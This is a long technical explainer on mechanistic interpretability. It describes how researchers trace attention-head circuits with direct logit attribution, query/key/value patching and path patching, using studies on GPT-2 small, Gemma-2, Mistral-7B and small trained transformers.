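In GPT-2 small, name mover head 9.9 uses different cues to find the correct name depending on the order of the names. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name. Four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 attends to that name because of it. When the answer is the first name, this signal wouldn't work, and the head relies on more general cues about repeated structure. Averaging the head's attention to the correct name would not reveal this difference. Pythia-160M's circuits varied more with the wording of the sentence than with the order of the names.

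Franco and colleagues found a similar contrast in mGPT, a multilingual model. It used many of the same components for the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but some of the signals differed by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, although this comparison is based on only six language pairs.

ACC++ identifies what a head's attention depends on, but the model's answer doesn't always depend on the same things. Franco and colleagues removed some of the signals in the Mary-and-John task and found that this often affected performance. ACC++ can also find that an MLP wrote a signal, but it doesn't trace which earlier components caused the MLP to write it. If an MLP computes one of the algorithm's intermediate variables, the analyst needs another method to find its inputs.

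## Tracing where a head's query, key and value come from

An attention pattern shows where a head attends, but not why it attends there or what information it reads. To find how heads combine into an algorithm, researchers usually work backwards from the answer. They find the heads that write the answer, then the earlier components that supply those heads' queries, keys and values, and repeat this for those components until they reach the prompt tokens.

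### Heads that write the answer

The trace starts with direct logit attribution, which uses a single run to compute each head's direct contribution to the logit difference. This contribution is $c \cdot (u_A - u_B)$, where $c$ is the vector the head writes at the last position. If the logit difference on the pointer prompt "x = 4, y = 9, a = x, b = y, a =" is 3, a head that copies the 4 to the last position might contribute 2.4 of it.

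This method finds only the last step. Under the lazy algorithm, the head that fetches the name x at position 18 gets a score near zero because it writes a name rather than a digit, even though the answer depends on it. The score also leaves out anything a head contributes through a later MLP. Layer normalisation makes the products inexact. Wang and colleagues did not correct for this in GPT-2 small, after finding that the available corrections were complicated and gave similar results.

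### Separate patches for query, key and value

Once we have found a head that writes the answer, we can separately replace its query, keys and values with those from another run. Patching the query or the keys can change where the head attends. Patching the values changes only the information the head copies, not its attention pattern.

For the pointer task, we can use the prompts with swapped pointers and with swapped values, and a third prompt that swaps the names in the first two statements: "y = 4, x = 9, a = x, b = y, a =". All three have the answer 9. The table shows the answer we should expect after patching one input of the last head in the clean run, whose answer is 4.

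| Last head | Other run | Query patched | Keys patched | Values patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy, reads position 3 | Pointers swapped | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Lazy, reads position 3 | Names swapped | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Lazy, reads position 3 | Values swapped | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Eager, reads position 11 | Any of the three | 4 | 4 | 9 |

If patching the query changes the answer, the head's query matches something different in the other run. If patching the keys changes the answer, the positions give the query something different to match. If patching the values changes the answer while the attention pattern stays fixed, the head moves whatever is at the position it reads. The last eager head's query always matches "a", and the head copies what is there, so the analyst should next find the component that wrote the value at position 11. For the lazy head with swapped pointers, the analyst should find the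 component that wrote the name at position 18.

In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran patches of this kind on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. Each image was a strip of panels, each showing a letter inside a shape, and the prompt asked for the letter in one of the shapes. In the example here, the base run uses a question about a star, and the source run uses a different image and a question about a heart. The researchers built each pair of runs so that each kind of information a patch could carry would make the model answer with a different letter. They patched heads that were active at the word "star".

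| Patched input | Letter it should produce, read from the base image | How often it did |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | The one inside the heart | 81.0% |
| Keys | The one at the place where the star is in the source image | 83.1% |
| Queries and keys | The one at the place where the heart is in the source image | 95.0% |
| Values | The original answer | 95.4% |

This is strong evidence that the queries carry the request and the keys carry the layout, because a patch that only damaged the model would be unlikely to produce the predicted letter so often. The result for the values doesn't show that they are unimportant. The heads write the location of the panel, and a given panel has the same location in both images, so the patch replaced a location with itself.

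Gandikota and colleagues then looked at the colon just before the answer and found 16 "relay heads", mostly in layers 19 to 23. When they patched only the values these heads read, leaving the queries and keys unchanged, in 87.5% of cases the answer changed to the letter at the heart's position in the source image. So the relay heads fetch a stored location, as the last eager head fetches a stored digit.

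*Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) describes a narrower patch, which replaces the keys and values that the output positions read from one token with those from another run, but leaves the residual stream at that token unchanged. The token belonged to D, one of three input variables. The answer moved towards the other run's answer when the two runs differed in D, but not when they differed in either of the other variables. This control helps rule out the possibility that inserting any foreign activation on this route would change the answer.

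### Path patching

Separate patches reveal which input carries the difference, but not which earlier component put it there. Path patching tests one sender and one receiver at a time. Let $r_t(x)$ be the residual stream that the receiver $t$ reads on prompt $x$, and let $h_s(x)$ be the output of the sender $s$. For a patch from prompt $x'$, the receiver gets

$$r_t' = r_t(x) - h_s(x) + h_s(x'),$$

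which is its old input minus the sender's old output plus the new one. All other components still read $h_s(x)$. To test only the query, the analyst computes $r_t' W_Q$ and leaves the receiver's key and value as they were.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes a component's input as a sum of messages from earlier components. If two senders feed the same input, patching both changes that input by the sum of the changes from patching each alone. The effects on the answer may not add up, because the receiver may pass its input through a softmax or another non-linear function.

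Wang and colleagues introduced the procedure for GPT-2 small:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save all activations.
2. Run it on the original prompt again with the sender's output from the other prompt, while freezing every other head at its original output.
3. Save the query, key or value that the receiver computes in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more with the saved value in the receiver, let everything after it respond normally, and measure the change in the logit difference.

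Freezing the other heads blocks routes through them. However, Wang and colleagues let the MLPs and layer normalisation respond, so their "direct effect" includes routes through MLPs. The formula above describes the stricter version, in which the MLPs are frozen too.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching for distinguishing two structures that look the same when one patches whole components. In one, A affects the output C only through B. In the other, A affects C directly, and B reads A and boosts the signal. For example, suppose A and X are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and a model computes C in one of these ways:

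$$\text{mediated: } B = 3A,\ \ C = B + 2X \qquad\qquad \text{direct and boosted: } B = A + 2X,\ \ C = 2A + B$$

| Patch from the corrupted run | Fall in C, mediated | Fall in C, direct and boosted |
|---|---|---|
| All of A's output | 3 | 3 |
| All of B's output | 3 | 3 |
| All of X's output | 2 | 2 |
| Only the path from A to C | 0 | 2 |
| Only the path from A to B | 3 | 1 |

No sweep over single components could distinguish these models, whereas patching either path from A does.

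Gandikota and colleagues ran such a test on the image task. They patched the heads at the word "star" and passed the result only to the relay heads of an otherwise unedited run. The answer changed as predicted in 89.0% of cases. When they kept the patch but restored the relay heads' original values, the original answer returned in 99.8% of cases. Almost all the earlier heads' effect therefore passes through the relay heads.

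Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from pairs of components to whole routes from input to output. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that each add their output to the stream:

$$G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input occurs four times, once for each route. Giving each occurrence its own copy yields

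$$f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

If we replace only $x_3$ with another prompt, the output changes only to the extent that the second layer uses what the first layer computed. To test a whole hypothesis, we replace the input on every route that is unimportant under the hypothesis and check that the output stays the same.

They applied this to the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer, attention-only model trained on web text, in which each input of the induction head has one source. They scored each claim so that 0% meant it did no better than ignoring the induction heads, and 100% meant it gave the original loss on every token.

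| Input of the induction heads | Source in the standard account | Explained | Explained after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | The token at the source position, read directly | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Query | The current token, read directly | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Key | The previous-token head | 53.3% | 55.8% |
| All three together | | 28.2% | 48.6% |

The refined version also let the value and query receive their token through first-layer heads that attend to their own position. For the key, it included every first-layer head but let them carry only the preceding token. Letting keys and queries use the last three tokens raised the combined figure to 55.2%. The sources in the standard account are real, but in this model each input also draws on others. A trace that keeps only the strongest source at each step can miss a large part of the behaviour.

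### The routine in the indirect object identification circuit

Wang and colleagues established the backward trace on the Mary-and-John task, which they call indirect object identification. For path patching, they took the sender's output from sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names.

| Route patched | Heads found | Reads from → to | Proposed job |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the logits | Name movers 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Last token → "Mary" | Copy the name they attend to |
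| To the logits | Negative name movers 10.7, 11.10 | Last token → "Mary" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| To the name movers' queries | Inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Last token → second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| To the inhibition heads' values | Duplicate-token heads 0.1, 3.0 | Second "John" → first "John" | Signal the repetition and its position |
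| To the inhibition heads' values | Induction heads 5.5, 6.9 | Second "John" → token after first "John" | The same |
| To the induction heads' keys | Previous-token heads 2.2, 4.11 | Token after first "John" → first "John" | Mark what came before |

(A seventh type, the backup name movers, takes over when the main ones are ablated.)

After each round of patching, Wang and colleagues ran experiments to test what the newly identified heads do. *The Same But Different* (2024) calls path patching the most standard technique in the field, but notes that on its own it identifies only which heads are important. To test the name movers, Wang and colleagues simulated what each head would write if it attended fully to a single name. That name was among the top five predicted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

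They also asked what the inhibition heads pass on. It could be the name "John" or the position of its first occurrence. They patched these heads from sentences in which one signal was reversed or, in the case of the name, replaced with an unrelated one. The logit difference was close to

$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}},$$

where each $S$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for an unrelated name. The position therefore matters more than the name. Adding text to the start of the sentence, which shifts both mentions equally, had no effect, so the signal probably encodes the distance between them.

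The trace also helps distinguish between two versions of the induction circuit, one based on key composition and the other on query composition. Wang and colleagues found that some earlier heads affected the induction heads' keys, but found none that significantly affected their queries. For this task at least, the result favours the key-composition version, which marks each position with its preceding token.

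Wang and colleagues ruled out some branches of the trace by argument, without testing them. They didn't trace the name movers' values because these heads seemed to copy their input. They also skipped the keys, arguing that "Mary" occurs too early in the sentence for its position to hold much information about the task. Both reasons are plausible, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' results on induction heads suggest that such branches can matter.

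Oh and Demberg used the same routine on the box task, in which a prompt swaps the contents of two boxes and then asks about one. In Gemma 2 9B, the trace alternated between queries and values. One group of heads supplied the queries of the heads that retrieve the object, a second supplied the first group's values, a third supplied the second group's queries, and so on. After pruning, the circuit had 38 of the model's 672 heads and an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the full model and 0.34 for random sets of 38 heads. This is good evidence that these heads account for most of the model's performance on the task. The number of steps is less certain, because Oh and Demberg took five roles from an earlier study and fixed in advance how many heads to select at each stage.

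### A full trace in a small trained model

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, carried out a backward trace from the answer to the prompt and then used the result to steer the model. Their model learns rules from the prompt and applies them to new symbols. A shortened prompt looks like this:

`A S B | A=red | B=blue | D=pink | B S D=pink blue pink`

The question, "A S B", comes first. The next three entries give the colours of A, B and D. The last entry uses B and D to show that the function S gives the colour of its second argument, then the first, then the second again, so the answer to "A S B" is "blue red blue". Each real prompt defines two to four functions and three or four colours, and the answers have two to five colours.

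The model is an encoder-decoder transformer. The encoder and decoder each have two layers, with eight heads per attention block. The encoder processes the whole prompt, and its positions can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. The decoder generates the answer one colour at a time. Some of its heads use cross-attention, in which the query comes from the decoder and the keys and values come from the encoder. After training on 10,000 prompts, the model got 94% of 2,000 test prompts right. The test prompts used combinations of colours and functions that had not occurred in training, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers.

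#### The algorithm

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri describe three steps:

1. Unbind. In "B S D=pink blue pink", pink belongs to D, the third token of "B S D", and blue belongs to B, the first. The function's output becomes the list "third, first, third".
2. Rebind. In the question "A S B", A is first and B is third, so red becomes "first" and blue becomes "third".
3. Produce. The list "third, first, third" now gives "blue red blue".

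The intermediate variables are two positions attached to colours, one from the function's definition and one from the question. Because these variables are positions, not colours, the same steps work for any symbols.

#### From the answer to the prompt

Direct logit attribution, adjusted for the final layer normalisation, showed that one cross-attention head in the decoder's second layer contributes most to predicting the correct colours. This "output head" attends to the colour that comes next in the answer. For the first three colours, its strongest attention fell on the right one more than 90% of the time. Its output also aligns with the unembedding vector of the colour it attends to, so the head copies colours to the model's output. Two other heads do similar work and partly compensate for it later in the answer.

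The next task was to explain how this head finds the right colour. To trace its keys, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri froze its queries and replaced the contributions of all encoder heads but one with their averages. They then measured how often the output head still attended to the right colour. For heads further back they patched chains of connections, such as an early encoder head into the values of a later one and from there into the keys of the output head. They traced the queries in a similar way and arrived at this circuit:

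| Head | Reads | Passes on | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-broadcast head, encoder layer 1 | From each symbol to its copy in the question | The symbol's position in the question | Values of the pairing head |
| Primitive-pairing head, encoder layer 2 | From each colour to its symbol | The same position | Keys of the output head |
| Two retrieval heads, encoder layer 2 | From each colour in a definition to its symbol and to the function symbol | The positions of both | Values of the scanner head |
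| Scanner head, decoder layer 1 | From each step of the answer to the colour at that step of the definition | The symbol's position in the definition | Queries of the output head |
| Output head, decoder layer 2 | From each step of the answer to the colour whose key matches | The colour | Logits |

At the first step of the answer, the scanner head reads the first colour in "pink blue pink". That pink carries the position "third", because D is third in "B S D". The output head then attends to the colour marked "third" in the question, which is blue, and writes it.

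The two retrieval heads illustrate why the type of ablation matters. Keeping a single encoder head works well when several heads supply the same information, because any one of them is enough. It failed here because the scanner head needs both the position of D and the position of S, which together determine where D falls within "B S D". Removing one head at a time revealed both retrieval heads. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri only hypothesise that the model compares the two positions in this way.

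They also checked that the heads carry the positions the algorithm requires. The question-broadcast head's outputs and the output head's keys both formed separate clusters by the symbol's position in the question. Ablating the question-broadcast head, along with a head that does similar work, removed the clusters from the next head's output. This shows that the position information arrives through those two heads, whereas the clusters alone would show only that it is present.

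#### Steering the answer

In "A S B", red is tagged "first" and blue is tagged "third". Tang, Lake and Jazayeri swapped the position information of A and B where it enters the values of the question-broadcast head, and froze the components that supply the output head's queries. The algorithm predicts that a query for "first" will then match blue instead of red.

The output head's attention moved to the swapped colour as predicted, and shuffling the positions at random did not produce this shift. The logits of the correct colours fell and those of the swapped colours rose, but accuracy dropped only from 94% to 76%. If this route alone controlled the answer, the model should have given the swapped colours on nearly every question with two arguments. The edit is therefore strong evidence for what the output head matches on, but weaker evidence that the circuit accounts for the model's answers.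 Tang, Lake and Jazayeri attribute the gap to the other two heads that write colours.

#### Limits of the trace

Removing any single head did little harm to the model's performance, so more than one head can carry out each step. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri chose to describe a minimal sufficient circuit, which can produce the behaviour alone and in which every head has a different role. This makes the algorithm easy to read but leaves out parallel ways the model can reach the answer.

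They also set the MLPs aside, citing Wang and colleagues as evidence that MLPs matter less for tasks of this kind. That evidence is mixed. GPT-2 small could still do the task when Wang and colleagues removed any one MLP after the first, but it failed when they removed all of those MLPs together. In the colour task, an MLP could play a part in comparing the positions of D and S.

The three steps don't cover how the model selects the right definition when the prompt defines several functions. Linear probes failed to recover the identity of a function from any of the model's activations, which suggests that the model doesn't store a separate representation of what each function does.

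The mechanism also depends on the order of the symbols. Moving the function symbol to the front, so that "A S B" became "S A B", reduced performance to chance. However, a second model with three layers in each part and four heads per layer learned a similar circuit. It reached 96% on a harder version of the task, and all the important heads reappeared, although two had merged into one. The circuit is therefore not specific to one training run, but both models were small and trained only on this kind of task.

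### When a whole head is too coarse

A trace made of heads assumes that each head does one job. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found a counterexample when they looked for behaviour their account of induction had missed. On repeated tokens such as "Newport", the model did better than their account predicted, even where induction didn't explain it. They proposed that one of the two induction heads also does what they call parroting. It attends to earlier tokens that tend to recur in text, whatever came before them, and makes the model more likely to predict them again. Adding the routes needed for parroting raised the share explained from 55.2% to 73.5%. Patching the whole head would mix the effects of the two jobs.

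In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) split heads into smaller units while studying multi-hop induction. In the two-hop version, the prompt contains the pairs "a b" and "b c" and ends with "a", so the model must go from a to b and then from b to c. Their transformers had only attention layers, with one head each, so a list of important heads could at most show which layers mattered.

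They described each head by the directions in its weights, writing the matrix $M = W_Q W_K^{\top}$ as a sum of simple matching rules:

$$M \approx \sum_k c_k B_k$$

Here each $B_k$ is a rule and $c_k$ is its strength in the trained model. The four basic rules for pairs of tokens match a token with the same token, a token with one that usually accompanies it, a position with itself, or a position with the one before. In the second layer, the query can use either the original embedding or the first head's output, and so can the key. These four combinations are the terms in the expansion of the attention score for a two-layer model. Combining them with the four rules gives 16 directions for the second head. The first head has four directions, and the output layer has eight.

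An ordinary induction circuit needs only three of these 28 directions, one for each head and one for the output layer.

For two-hop induction, Musat and colleagues trained deeper models, projected the weights onto the corresponding directions and ablated the directions that didn't affect performance. The remaining circuits contained the directions needed for the two lookups and a few "aiding" directions, which reduced attention to irrelevant tokens and raised accuracy slightly. The aiding directions belong to the same heads as the expected ones, so a search over whole heads could not have found them. Path patching into a head's query would also measure the combined effect of the main match and the aiding directions.

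The aiding directions make little difference to accuracy, so a description of the algorithm could reasonably leave them out. But because of them, a correct list of heads and connections may not fully explain why a head attends where it does. The method also depends on knowing the possible matching rules in advance. Musat and colleagues derived theirs from the task's symmetries and proved that training preserves this structure under idealised conditions, such as orthogonal embeddings. When a model's weights lie partly outside these directions, the projection describes them only partially.

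## Multi-step algorithms found in small and pretrained transformers

Researchers can check a trace most easily when they know every intermediate answer in advance, so several of the most detailed accounts of longer procedures come from small transformers trained on artificial tasks. One study has traced a comparable chain of steps in pretrained models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

### Climbing a tree one level per layer

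Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, trained a transformer to find paths in trees. Each prompt lists the parent-child links of a random 16-node binary tree, then gives a goal leaf and the root. The model must write the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. The model had six layers with one attention head each, and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

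Choosing a child at each branch is difficult because the wrong one may lead to a dead end several levels down. Working upwards from the goal avoids the choice, because every node has only one parent. Brinkmann and colleagues found that the model does this, which is called backward chaining. For example, suppose the links are A→B, B→C, C→D and A→E, the goal is D, and the path so far contains only A. Working upwards from D leads to C, then B, then A, so the next node on the path is B.

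| Layer | What the head does at the last position | Node it writes there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the goal | D |
| 2 | Finds the link that ends in D | C |
| 3 | Finds the link that ends in C | B |

B is a child of A, so the next node on the path is B.

The layer-1 head also copies each parent's name to the position of its child, much as a previous-token head does. Heads in later layers, which Brinkmann and colleagues call deduction heads, find the position of the current node and copy the parent stored there. They work like induction heads in reverse, returning the token that came before the earlier copy of the current token. Each layer after the first can climb one level, so the six-layer model can climb five.

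If this account is right, the head in layer $\ell$ writes the node $\ell - 1$ levels above the goal and nothing else that matters. Its output should then be interchangeable between any two trees that share that node. Brinkmann and colleagues swapped the outputs between such trees, a test called causal scrubbing, and measured how much of the model's advantage over uniform guessing survived:

$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

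Each $L$ is a test loss. The score stayed close to 100% for paths of up to five links. This is strong evidence for the intermediate variables as well as the heads, because the two trees could differ in everything except the one node.

On longer paths, the heads in the first four layers still fitted the description. Swapping the outputs of the heads in the last two layers made the model give wrong answers with high confidence, so those heads must do something other than what was described when the goal is far away.

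### What the model does when it runs out of layers

For goals more than five levels down, the model also climbs from other nodes in parallel. It does this at what Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens, which are tokens with no other use, such as commas or tokens whose information the model has already copied elsewhere. For example, a register token may hold the subpath A→E→B while the last position has climbed from the goal G only as far as B→C→G. The model can then copy the subpath to the last position, join the two at B, and move up several levels at once.

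The register tokens come before the goal in the prompt, so the subpaths stored there can't depend on it. Most registers seem to have a usual starting node. The subpath at position 36, for example, usually started from node 6, unless node 6 was a leaf or had not yet occurred. In the terms of the pointer task, the model climbs from the goal lazily but computes the subpaths eagerly.

Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the activations at the register tokens after layer 4 with those from another tree. This had no effect on paths of up to four links, very little effect on paths of five, and a significant effect on longer paths, as expected from the depth limit.

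The heads in layers 5 and 6 also apply a rule of thumb, which is to prefer a child that has children of its own. A leaf that isn't the goal can't be on the path. The heads attend to every link except those that start at the current node. Each link they attend to lowers the logit of its child and raises the logit of its parent, which has the following results:

| Node | Lowered as a child | Raised as a parent | Net change |
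|---|---|---|---|
| Child of the current node, with children | No | Yes | Up |
| Child of the current node, without children | No | No | None |
| Leaf elsewhere in the tree | Yes | No | Down |
| Inner node elsewhere in the tree | Yes | Yes | Roughly none |

(The heads also lower the logits of nodes already on the path.)

The rule does not clearly favor either child when both have children of their own. It still helps in training because long paths in these trees have few branches.

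Brinkmann and colleagues then repeated the swapping test without changing what the last two heads read from the register tokens and the links. This time the model kept most of its performance on paths of all lengths. This supports the account of long paths, but the test left both extra mechanisms intact, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

The analysis also covers only prompts that list the links from the leaves up to the root, although the model was trained on shuffled lists. Early observations on other orders suggested similar mechanisms with different register tokens. Each node had one token as a parent and another as a child, which makes matching easier than in ordinary text.

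### A logic problem for pretrained models

*A Implies B* looks for a chain of steps in models that did not train on the task. It covers Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B, and its problems follow a fixed template with random letters:

| Part of the prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| Rules | P or Q implies R. S implies T. |
| Facts | P is true. Q is false. S is true. |
| Question | The truth value of R |
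| Expected answer | P is true. P or Q implies R; R True. |

The prompt contains four worked examples before the problem for Gemma-2-9B and six for Mistral-7B. The researchers gave these two models only problems with "or" because the models did worse on problems with "and". Gemma-2-9B got about 83% of the proofs right. In a test on 400 problems, Mistral-7B got 96% right when the question was about the rule with one premise and 70% when it was about the "or" rule.

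The researchers analysed the first word of the proof, which here is P. To produce it, the model has to find the rule that concludes R, find the facts about P and Q, and choose the fact that settles the question. All the models' mistakes on "or" problems occurred at this word. In the problems the models had to solve, S was always true, because otherwise P might be the only true letter and a model could find it without using the question.

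### The search with swapped questions

The corrupted prompt differs from the original only in asking about T instead of R, which changes the first word of the proof from P to S. The researchers noised one head at a time and scored the result from 0 (the model prefers P as before) to 1 (it prefers S as strongly as in the corrupted run), usually across 60 pairs of prompts.

Most MLPs scored below 0.1. The exception was the first-layer MLP, which the researchers regard as part of the token embedding. Only a few attention heads had a large effect. The researchers then patched the query, key and value of these heads separately and looked at where the heads attended. They sorted 13 heads in Gemma-2-9B into four families.

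| Family | Heads | Reads from → to | Input that matters when the question changes | Attention on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | 19.11, 21.7, 22.5, 23.12 | "R" in the question → "R" at the end of its rule | Query | Over 85% (head 19.11) |
| Rule-moving | 20.7, 23.6, 24.15 | Final colon → "R" in the question | Value | About 50% (head 23.6) |
| Fact-processing | 24.5, 25.7, 26.0, 26.12 | Final colon → "P is true" | Query | About 60% (head 26.12) |
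| Decision | 28.12, 30.9 | Final colon → "P" | Query | About 80% (head 30.9) |

Head 23.6 always attends to the last letter of the question. When the question changes, only the head's value vector at that position matters, because the rule-locating heads have written something different there. Heads in the other three families attend to different positions when the question changes.

The percentages exclude attention to the worked examples, including any attention sink at the start of the text, so they may overstate how active the heads are. The decision head's figure also comes only from problems the model answered correctly.

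The families of heads follow one another through the layers only roughly. Head 23.12 locates the rule in layer 23, too late for the rule-moving heads 20.7 and 23.6 to use its result, so only the third rule-moving head, 24.15, can pass it on. The order of steps therefore applies to the families as groups, and individual heads may repeat work that others have done.

### Tests of the individual steps

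To test the rule-locating heads, the researchers swapped the order of the two rules, which leaves the answer unchanged. In the original run, they then replaced the keys at the rule positions with those from the reordered prompt. A head whose query matches "R" should now attend to the end of the wrong rule, which should reduce the model's preference for P. Patching the keys of heads 17.9, 19.11, 22.5 and 23.12 had the largest effects.

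Three of these heads are in the rule-locating family, which is good evidence for their role. Head 17.9 is not in the circuit, and head 21.7 is in the circuit but not on this list. Also, two heads share each key in Gemma-2-9B, so patching a key is not enough to determine which of the two responded.

For the later steps, the researchers swapped the truth values of P and Q, which changes the answer from P to Q. In Mistral-7B, only one set of keys at the positions of the facts had a clear effect, with a score of about 0.34, and two of the four heads that use it are in the fact-processing family. At the final colon, patching the query of decision head 19.8 scored about 0.28, while patching the keys or values there had little effect. This fits the proposed order, in which the fact-processing heads collect the truth values and the decision heads use the result to determine where they attend. The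 scores are well below 1, so each of these activations carries only part of the information.

In Gemma-2-9B, the same exchange also gave a large score to head 27.15, which isn't in the circuit. The head attends to the end of the prompt like one that moves information, but the researchers lacked the resources to test whether it does.

### Is the circuit enough?

To test the whole circuit, the researchers ran the original prompt but gave every head outside the circuit its output from the prompt about T. The table shows the resulting logit difference between P and S as a share of the normal one. A value of 1 means the model prefers P as strongly as usual, and −1 means it prefers S by the same amount.

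| Heads left to work normally | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Whole circuit | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Circuit without rule-locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| Circuit without rule-moving heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| Circuit without fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| Circuit without decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |

Thirteen heads are thus enough to carry almost the full effect of changing the question in Gemma-2-9B, as long as the MLPs can respond freely. The researchers conclude that every family of heads is critical. This is convincing for the rule-locating and decision heads, but less so for the fact-processing heads in Gemma-2-9B, since the circuit without them still covers 60% of the distance from −1 to 0.94.

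The choice of wrong answer may explain the difference. Telling P from S requires finding the right rule but not knowing the truth values of P and Q. A circuit that found the right rule and then raised the logits of both P and Q could score well here and still often begin the proof with the wrong letter. The experiment that swaps the truth values is therefore better evidence for the fact-processing step than this table is.

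*A Implies B* also describes the models' reasoning as lazy, because the circuit becomes active only when the model processes the question. The prompt's layout supports part of this claim, since the rules come before the facts and the position of "R" in its rule therefore can't hold the answer.

But the model could mark each fact with the rule it belongs to before reading the question. Those marks would be identical in the two prompts, so neither the search nor the sufficiency test could detect them. The researchers say they looked only for the parts of the circuit that depend on the question and did not analyse how earlier layers prepare the rules and facts. The evidence shows that the model selects the rule and the fact after reading the question, but not how much preparation it has done by then.

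### The same steps in other models

Mistral-7B has the same four families of attention heads in earlier layers (9 to 19). The clearest rule-locating head, 12.9, put 93% of its attention on the last letter of the correct rule. Rule-moving head 13.11 put 54% of its attention on the letter in the question, about ten times as much as on any other position.

The models don't match perfectly. Mistral's fact-processing heads attend less to false facts, but they don't consistently pick out the correct fact. Head 15.8 moves information only when the question is about the rule with one premise. Head 14.24 mostly locates rules, but also including it at the final colon improved the circuit's score. The researchers don't know what it does there.

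Patching single heads also missed two rule-locating heads, 9.25 and 9.26. The researchers added them after patching whole groups of four heads that share keys and values. They suggest that single-head patching missed them because the other heads in a group may do similar work and outweigh the patched one.

After writing the first fact, the models have to state the rule. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B both reuse their rule-locating and decision heads for this, at other positions. This makes it less likely that these heads are specific to the first word of the proof.

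The researchers tested Gemma-2-27B on problems with "and" as well as "or". They report its accuracy as 86% in one passage and nearly perfect in another. They again found the four families of heads, plus heads that attend to the words "and" and "or" in the rule. When they swapped the two words in the prompt, heads 23.13 and 23.31 had the strongest direct effects on the decision heads. Some fact-processing heads also wrote directly to the output, whereas in Gemma-2-9B they worked mostly through the decision heads.

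The researchers see this as a difference between models of different sizes. However, they analysed the 9-billion-parameter model only on "or" problems, where a model doesn't need to read the operator, so the extra heads may reflect the wider task. Limited computing resources also made the analysis of the larger model less thorough.

### A small model that merges the steps

The researchers had expected pretrained models to mix the steps together, because that is what they found in small models trained only on this kind of problem. Their main small model had three layers, three heads per layer and no MLPs. It got every test answer right on longer problems, which had an extra rule in each chain of reasoning.

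In this model, the second layer writes a signal at the question's last letter that shows which chain the question is about. For the simple chain, the third layer puts over 90% of its attention on that letter. For the chain with "and" or "or", this share falls below 5%, and the third layer reads the rules and facts instead.

Interventions on the signal had uneven results:

- On questions about the simple chain, subtracting the average signal made the model consistently give the right first word for the other chain.
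- On questions about the "and/or" chain, adding it moved over 95% of the attention to the question's letter. However, in more than 90% of cases the model did not give the right first word for the simple chain.

Probes suggest that this is because adding the signal makes the third layer read from a position where the answer isn't available. For a question about the simple chain, a linear probe could read that chain's first word from the second layer with over 97% accuracy. For a question about the other chain, no probe at the question's letter or any later position exceeded 32.7%.

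For the "and/or" chain, a probe on the residual stream after the model's second layer always picked a false variable when the operator was "and" and a true one when it was "or", but the variable could belong to the wrong rule. Two heads in the third layer carried the two variables that start the chain. The answer must have the right truth value and belong to the right rule, so the model can filter by truth value and look up the rule separately, then combine the results. The pretrained models instead use the rule to find the fact.

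The researchers also replaced the second layer's stream with one from a prompt that used the other operator, and accuracy fell from 100% to 71%. Some answers should stay correct after this swap, because when both starting variables have the same truth value, the operator doesn't change which first words are correct.

*A Implies B* contrasts these small models with the lazy pretrained ones. The probe results are weak support for that contrast, because they come from the question's letter and later positions, where a lazy algorithm would also compute. The small models also trained on longer problems in a different format. And not all small models merge the steps. The tree model climbs one level at a time, and Tang, Lake and Jazayeri found separate steps in their few-layer model.

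### Reasoning spread over extra positions

A model can do more steps than it has layers if it writes intermediate results and reads them back, as in chain-of-thought prompting. In latent chain-of-thought, the model produces a few vectors instead of written steps and uses each one as the next input. Nobody can read these vectors as text, so activation patching is one of the few ways to test whether they hold a sequence of intermediate results.

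Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied a training method of this kind called CODI. The same model learns both to write out the steps and to answer after six latent vectors, and training pushes its internal state just before the answer to be similar in the two cases. The task is a chain of multiplications:

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

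For the inputs 3, 4 and 6, the intermediate result $s_2$ is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13. The answer $s_3$ is 13 × 6 + 1 = 79, which is 29 modulo 50. The main model had three layers with two heads each.

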